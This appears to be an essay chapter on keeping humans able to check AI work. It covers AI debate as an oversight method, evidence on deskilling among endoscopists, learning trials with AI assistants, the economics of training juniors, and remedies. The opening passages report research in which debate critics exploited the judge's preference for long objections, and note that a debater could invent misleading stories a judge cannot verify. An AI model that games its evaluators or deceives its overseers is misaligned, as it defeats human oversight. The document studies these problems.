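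Criticism can still help when the same model writes the answer and the critique. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, one model did both, and its criticism protected the judge. Finding a flaw is a different task from producing an answer, so a model may succeed at one where it failed at the other. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise but were also better critics. Which of these abilities grows faster may vary by field.

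The same experiment also showed the second danger. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting objections to 150 words solved this but also prevented the critic from making more detailed points. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will usually teach critics to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

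Advocates of debate reply that an opponent has a strong incentive to expose a misleading argument, whereas nobody contradicts a single adviser. Results with human judges partly support this. But exposing an argument works only if the judge can verify evidence against it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without genuine quotations, a debater could have invented a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judges couldn't have known.

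How much a reviewer can verify depends on what she already knows. When two AI systems debate a scan, a lay judge may have to wait until the argument reaches something as simple as a date in the patient's record. A radiologist can settle the debate earlier, when one system claims that a shadow lies behind the heart and she can see that it doesn't. If the argument never reaches a claim the judge can check, she has to choose between the systems based on how convincing they sound.

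## Where will expert checkers come from if AI does the work?

A radiologist can judge between two AI systems' conflicting readings of a shadow on a scan because she has read thousands of scans herself. She learned this by doing her job, so hospitals rarely had to plan for it. If AI does most of the job, practising experts may lose their skill (*deskilling*), and their successors may never acquire it (*never-skilling*).

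Automation caused people to lose skills before AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a study of accountants who had relied on a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The accountants had stopped doing those tasks altogether, whereas an expert who reviews an AI's work still looks at cases every day. Studies of colonoscopy provide the best evidence on whether such experts also lose their skill.

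### Experienced endoscopists with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of skill, because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

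Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. From late 2021, the centres switched AI on or off according to the date. In the three months before this began, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The fall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

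Between the two periods, Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 procedures in the second period, not counting the first 100 at each centre, which the researchers excluded. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and patients from a waiting list may have fewer adenomas to find. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, points out that inspection time could have affected detection significantly.

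Detection was also lower than before in the examinations with AI, at 25.3% compared with 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. If the software helps doctors find adenomas, detection with AI should have risen, unless the doctors had lost a lot of skill within weeks or something else was lowering detection both with and without AI. A change in patients or workload could have done that. The centres with the highest rates beforehand also had the largest falls, as you would expect if they had just had an unusually good few months. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, although these were too rare for the study to detect a modest change.

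*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian study larger than the Polish one, which Mori had also worked on. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared rooms with and without AI at one Japanese centre over three years.

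| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced | Experienced and intermediate, no novices |
| Where the AI was during unassisted work | In use on other days | Gone | In use in other rooms |
| What counted as detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one adenoma |
| Unassisted detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% before, 27.2% after. Less experienced: 31.9% before, 36.3% after | Did not decline |

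The Norwegian and Polish results may be compatible. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The difference between the two studies' estimates could also be due to chance (p is about 0.07, calculated from the published intervals). The less experienced doctors' apparent gain disappeared once the analysis adjusted for differences between the doctors. Three of these seven doctors had below-average rates at the start and performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. The group had also practised for about 17 more months by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

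Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation, that any harm may wear off once the AI is removed. They measured doctors after it had gone, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. If the Polish doctors had lost knowledge, some of the loss should have remained at first after the AI was removed, but if they had only got used to letting the software do part of the looking, they could have recovered as soon as they knew it was not coming back. An earlier experiment, which both teams cite, found that people's eyes moved less across the image when AI was marking polyps.

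The Japanese study does not fit this explanation well, because its doctors also kept switching between AI and unassisted work. Doctors who started with high detection rates got better at unassisted examinations, while those who started with low rates showed no significant change. But over three years, the doctors could have improved for other reasons.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) point out that doctors in the Japanese study found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. They suspect that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In the *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so AI was unlikely to affect whether doctors found them, and that unmeasured differences between the patients probably explain the gap. That is plausible, but if the two groups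 of patients differed in how many cancers they had, they may also have differed in how many adenomas they had, which would weaken the study's evidence against deskilling.

Experienced doctors may get somewhat worse at working unaided within months of getting AI, but the evidence is too weak to say that they do. A better trial would randomly assign doctors, instead of days or rooms, to several months with or without AI, and then have both groups work unaided at the same time. All three studies measured how well doctors find growths themselves, but didn't test whether they became worse at noticing the AI's mistakes.

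A fall in unaided detection may also be less harmful than it sounds. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what the AI does reliably and pay more attention to the rest. An endoscopist might spend less effort watching for polyps and more on bringing every fold of the bowel into view for the software to examine. They think this becomes unsafe when nobody preserves the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or misleading. Doctors need those same skills to check the AI.

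### What people learn when AI helps them

Lenharo describes a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin, two researchers at the AI company Anthropic. In the trial, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task with a library (ready-made code) that was new to them. All could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, which reviewers have to do.

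According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the assistant did not make the engineers significantly faster, and those who delegated the work to it got the lowest scores. Engineers who stayed engaged with the problem while using the assistant learned more. But the engineers chose how to use it, so those who stayed engaged may have been more motivated or capable to begin with.

These engineers were professionals who failed to acquire a new skill rather than losing an old one, so never-skilling can also happen in mid-career, whenever an expert has to learn something new.

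Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates what a person produces with AI from what she can do alone. If K₀ is her unaided ability before a period of using AI and K₁ her unaided ability afterwards, she has learned

ΔK = K₁ − K₀.

Employers mostly see a trainee's AI-assisted work, which can improve even if her own knowledge stays the same or declines. She needs that knowledge when the AI is wrong, because its help is then misleading her.

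The best evidence that the kind of help matters comes from a trial that Fan reviews, in which Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied about 1,000 high-school students learning mathematics. Students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that they took without it. Students who used a version that gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice, and their exam results were not detectably different from those of students who had practised without AI. The researchers assigned the version at random, so the students' own choices can't explain the difference. But the hints seem only to have prevented the harm, not to have made students better at mathematics than ordinary practice would have.

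Other trials have found mixed effects of AI on learning. Fan reports that Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 1,222 people in several trials and found that they performed worse unaided after AI help, mainly if they had asked for solutions. Barcaui (2025) found that people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. But in Contractor and Reyes (2026), people who had had access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher when tested without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. Those who had asked for explanations of concepts gained the most, while those who had used the assistant to write text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

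In nearly all of these studies, people learned more when they did more of the thinking themselves. Fan considers the extra thinking a strong candidate explanation, but not an established one, because no trial randomly assigned how much thinking each person did. Most participants were students, and the researchers followed them for weeks at most. A medical specialist, by contrast, trains for years under supervisors who may notice if she can't work without AI.

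One study of doctors in training even found a benefit from training with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists trained with AI and three trained without it. In the first 1,000 examinations each did alone, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer on each inspection, perhaps because they had learned from frequent alerts to look carefully. With 6,000 patients, chance differences between patients are very unlikely to explain the result. But only six doctors took part, and the better endoscopists could have ended up in the AI-trained group by luck.

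### Learning the AI's mistakes

Trainees who learn from AI may also learn its errors. This differs from never-skilling, because such a trainee can become very accurate and still be useless as a checker.

Suppose an AI is right on 95% of yes/no cases, so it gets 50 in 1,000 wrong. One trainee learns from human teachers and becomes like the 80% expert in the earlier examples, who gets 40 of those 50 right. Another trainee learns from the AI's answers so thoroughly that she reproduces them. She is also right on 95% of cases, but she can't correct any of the AI's errors because she never disagrees with it. She would score higher than the first trainee on an ordinary exam, and only a test on cases that the AI gets wrong would reveal the problem.

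In the experiments with an invented disease described earlier, physicians who saw the outcomes still came to believe, wrongly, that a drug worked better for patients whom an AI had labelled as sensitive to it. People can therefore form false beliefs from an AI's output, at least in a subject they know nothing about, which is how trainees often start. Life.hu, a Hungarian lifestyle site, reports a study of 111 novice medical students in which misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate. Neither result shows how long such mistakes last once a trainee sees patients and works with colleagues who know better.

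### Who pays for the training?

An employer often takes on a trainee because she can do useful routine work while she learns. Fan cites economic models by Ide (2025) and by Garicano and Rayo (2025) in which automating such work removes junior staff's means of acquiring *tacit* skill, which people learn by practice and can't easily write down.

A simple example shows how the bargain can fail. Let v be the yearly value of the trainee's work, w her wage and t the cost of the time that senior staff spend teaching her. If she is free to leave once she has trained, the employer can't count on benefiting later, so it will hire her only if

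v ≥ w + t.

| | Value of her work (v) | Wage (w) | Teaching time (t) | Employer's yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $80,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 | +$5,000 |
| AI does most of the routine work | $30,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 | −$45,000 |
| AI also helps her work and teaches her | $65,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | +$5,000 |

In the second row, three years of training would cost the employer $135,000. If training raises the value of the trainee's work by $30,000 a year for the next 30 years, it is still an excellent investment. But most of the benefit goes to her and to whoever employs her later. She could pay for the training herself by accepting a wage of $5,000, but few people could live on that. Each employer would rather hire experts whom someone else has trained, and if every employer does this, there will be no new experts to hire.

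The third row shows that AI doesn't have to end the bargain, because it could make a trainee more productive and reduce the time others spend teaching her. But an employer can't easily tell whether her work is valuable because she is learning or because she is passing on the AI's answers. The engineers in the Anthropic trial completed their task, but that alone didn't show whether they had learned from it.

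Trainees can also lose contact with experts without losing their jobs. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, Matt Beane of the University of California, Santa Barbara, says that AI often helps senior engineers work faster and better but can harm younger ones, who benefit from working with experts. The same can happen in surgery, where trainees learn partly by assisting but may end up only watching if a robot lets the surgeon operate without help.

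*Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) interviewed junior software developers about how AI had changed their learning. In 12 of the 13 accounts, the developers no longer asked colleagues how to implement something or which library to use. They still asked about the project's conventions, business rules and overall design. Answering those questions may be a good use of a senior developer's time, since an AI is less likely to know a company's business rules. But a simple question can reveal that a junior colleague has misunderstood something, and an AI may answer it without noticing the misunderstanding.

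Employers may already be hiring fewer junior staff because of AI. Fan cites two early studies that found that junior hiring fell at firms that adopted AI.

AI is only one possible cause of the decline in entry-level hiring. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are in software, where companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. Firms that adopt AI may also have been reorganising for other reasons. Rousse and Scapini (2026) worry in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* that AI is eroding entry-level work, but they describe the early economic data as "somewhat cloudy".

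A profession could also take a long time to notice a shortage of experts. Suppose careers last 30 years and the number of people finishing their training halves. The profession then shrinks by only about 1.7% of its original size a year, or 8% after five years. If it restores its intake at that point and training takes ten years, it will be a quarter smaller by the time the new experts finish training. AI might have made them unnecessary by then, but if it hasn't, an employer that waited to find out will still need ten years to train more.

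### Keeping skills in use

One remedy is for experts to answer before they see the AI's answer. This keeps them practising and may reduce accuracy only slightly. According to Life.hu, 70 American doctors in one study averaged 85% diagnostic accuracy when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they answered first and the AI gave a second opinion, compared with 75% for those using conventional sources. The study didn't test whether answering first preserved the doctors' skills. We have good reason to expect it would, because psychologists have found that people often remember more from practice that feels harder, a pattern called *desirable difficulties*.

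An expert who answers before seeing the AI's answer saves no time, and she may become attached to her own answer. The dermatologists described earlier, who rated each skin lesion before seeing the AI's rating, seldom adopted its answer even when their own was wrong. Hospitals could ask for an independent answer on only a sample of cases, which would take less of the experts' time while keeping them in practice and showing whether their unaided accuracy was falling.

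A more demanding remedy is to schedule periods of work without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend this, along with separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. But the Polish centres had in effect already tried such a schedule. Their doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI in the second period, and unaided detection was still lower than before. If AI caused the fall, working without it about half the time did not prevent the fall, and if something else did, the study gives no reason to schedule such periods. Scheduled periods without AI may still be worthwhile over years, because doctors have more time to forget their skills.

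Working without a more accurate AI also harms some patients. If an expert is right 80% of the time and the AI 95%, she will make about 15 more errors than the AI would in every 100 cases she handles alone. Having the AI check her answers afterwards would prevent many of them. She could also practise on old cases, where her mistakes can't hurt anyone.

Aviation has faced a similar problem for longer. In a reply to letters about their study, Budzyń and colleagues cite research in which heavy automation had weakened pilots' manual flying skills. That supports having pilots regularly fly by hand, but it does not show how much practice they need. Manual flying also mainly prepares pilots to take over from the autopilot, whereas a reviewer needs to recognise when to take over from an AI that seems to be working perfectly. That is a different skill and may need different practice.

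Simulation can train both. A hospital could have radiologists read old scans with known outcomes and then show them the result, which they seldom learn in daily work. It could also add an AI's answers, some of them wrong, although planted errors have the limits discussed earlier. Among the trials Fan reviews, one by Kumar and colleagues (2026) comes closest to testing this kind of practice. In it, 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by almost a full standard deviation on most measures. This effect is much larger than in most of the other trials, but it may not carry over to reading scans, and the method depends on the AI judging the skill well.

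### AI as a teacher

The trial by Bastani and colleagues suggests that developers can reduce AI's harm to learning by making it withhold solutions. But an AI can also withhold too much help. In a semester-long trial of 329 students by Alsaiari and colleagues (2026), the odds of students revising their work were about three times as high for those who got direct advice on it as for those who got only prompts to reflect. Combining the two worked best.

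Learners can usually find another AI that will give them the answer, so they also need a reason not to use it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested the effect of charging for help. Participants solved logic puzzles, and some could buy AI help at either a low or a high price. Those offered the low price used it more. When everyone later worked without AI, average scores had risen by 1.95 points for people who never had AI, 1.66 for the high-price group and 1.32 for the low-price group. This order is consistent with cheap help reducing learning, but the difference between the no-AI and low-price groups could easily be chance.

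Rousse and Scapini propose an "AI-calibrated apprenticeship", in which novices use AI under the guidance of human mentors who make sure it builds their judgement instead of replacing it. A mentor might have a junior accountant predict what an AI's report will show before she opens it, then explain any difference. Rousse and Scapini call the proposal exploratory, and no trial has tested it. It also requires mentors' time, which helped make training unprofitable in the example above. Someone other than the employer may have to pay for it, as governments often do for hospital doctors' training. Regulators could also require firms that use AI in high-risk work to train a certain number of people. They would have to test what the trainees could do without AI, because otherwise firms could meet the requirement cheaply by having trainees approve the AI's answers.

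### Does a checker need to be able to do the work?

All of these remedies are expensive, and they may be unnecessary if people can learn to check work they could never do themselves. Many people already seem to do this. A film critic doesn't have to be able to direct, and a football coach doesn't have to play as well as the team.

Software developers are also starting to review work they could not have done alone. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI had let them do, and 36.9% described work that had previously been beyond their reach. The paper concludes that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers have to supply the judgement. The survey did not measure how well developers judged work that they could not have done alone.

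Rousse and Scapini distinguish the ability to carry out a task from the judgement to tell whether someone else has done it well. They think experts will increasingly need the judgement more than the ability, but they argue that people have historically formed this judgement through years of doing the work. A football coach, for example, is usually a former player, even if he is too old to play now. On this view, an expert who has lost the skill might remain a good checker for a long time, while someone who never acquired it would struggle from the start.

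The Anthropic trial offers some support, since the engineers who had AI help were worse at diagnosing errors in code afterwards. But they had not practised finding errors while using AI. A fair test would give two groups of trainees the same number of hours. One group would solve cases, and the other would judge AI answers to the same cases and learn each time whether they were right. Both groups would then check a new AI's answers, and researchers would compare how many errors each group caught and how many correct answers it rejected. If the group that had trained by judging AI answers did as well as the other, professions could train checkers without preserving all the routine work.

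Where expert checkers will come from probably depends on how they check the AI's work. If a checker solves each case herself, she has to be able to do the task. If she inspects the AI's reasons or tests its code, she may need only part of the skill, and she could perhaps learn that part without having done work on the same scale.

### Learning from a system that is better than the teachers

Even excellent training by human experts might not produce people who can match an AI that outperforms those experts. But students do surpass their teachers, most easily when they can check their work against something other than the teacher's opinion. A trainee who learns from biopsy results can discover that her professor overlooks a certain kind of tumour. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves learned something no human teacher could have shown them.

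How far a trainee can catch up with an AI depends on why the AI is better. Suppose it learned from a million scans with known outcomes. A trainee who studied 100 scans a day for 250 days a year would need 40 years to see as many. But people can learn from far fewer examples than an AI needs, so the gap in experience alone doesn't rule out catching up. If the AI relies on differences in brightness too faint for the human eye, however, more practice won't help her see them.

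A trainee doesn't have to match the AI's accuracy to be a useful checker, and matching it by learning the same things would leave her with the same blind spots. Training could therefore concentrate on what the AI tends to miss. But specialists train for years, and a hospital may replace its AI several times before a trainee qualifies, so a list of one model's typical mistakes may be out of date by then. She is more likely to keep using skills that give her information the AI doesn't have, such as examining the patient and asking about an old operation that nobody recorded.
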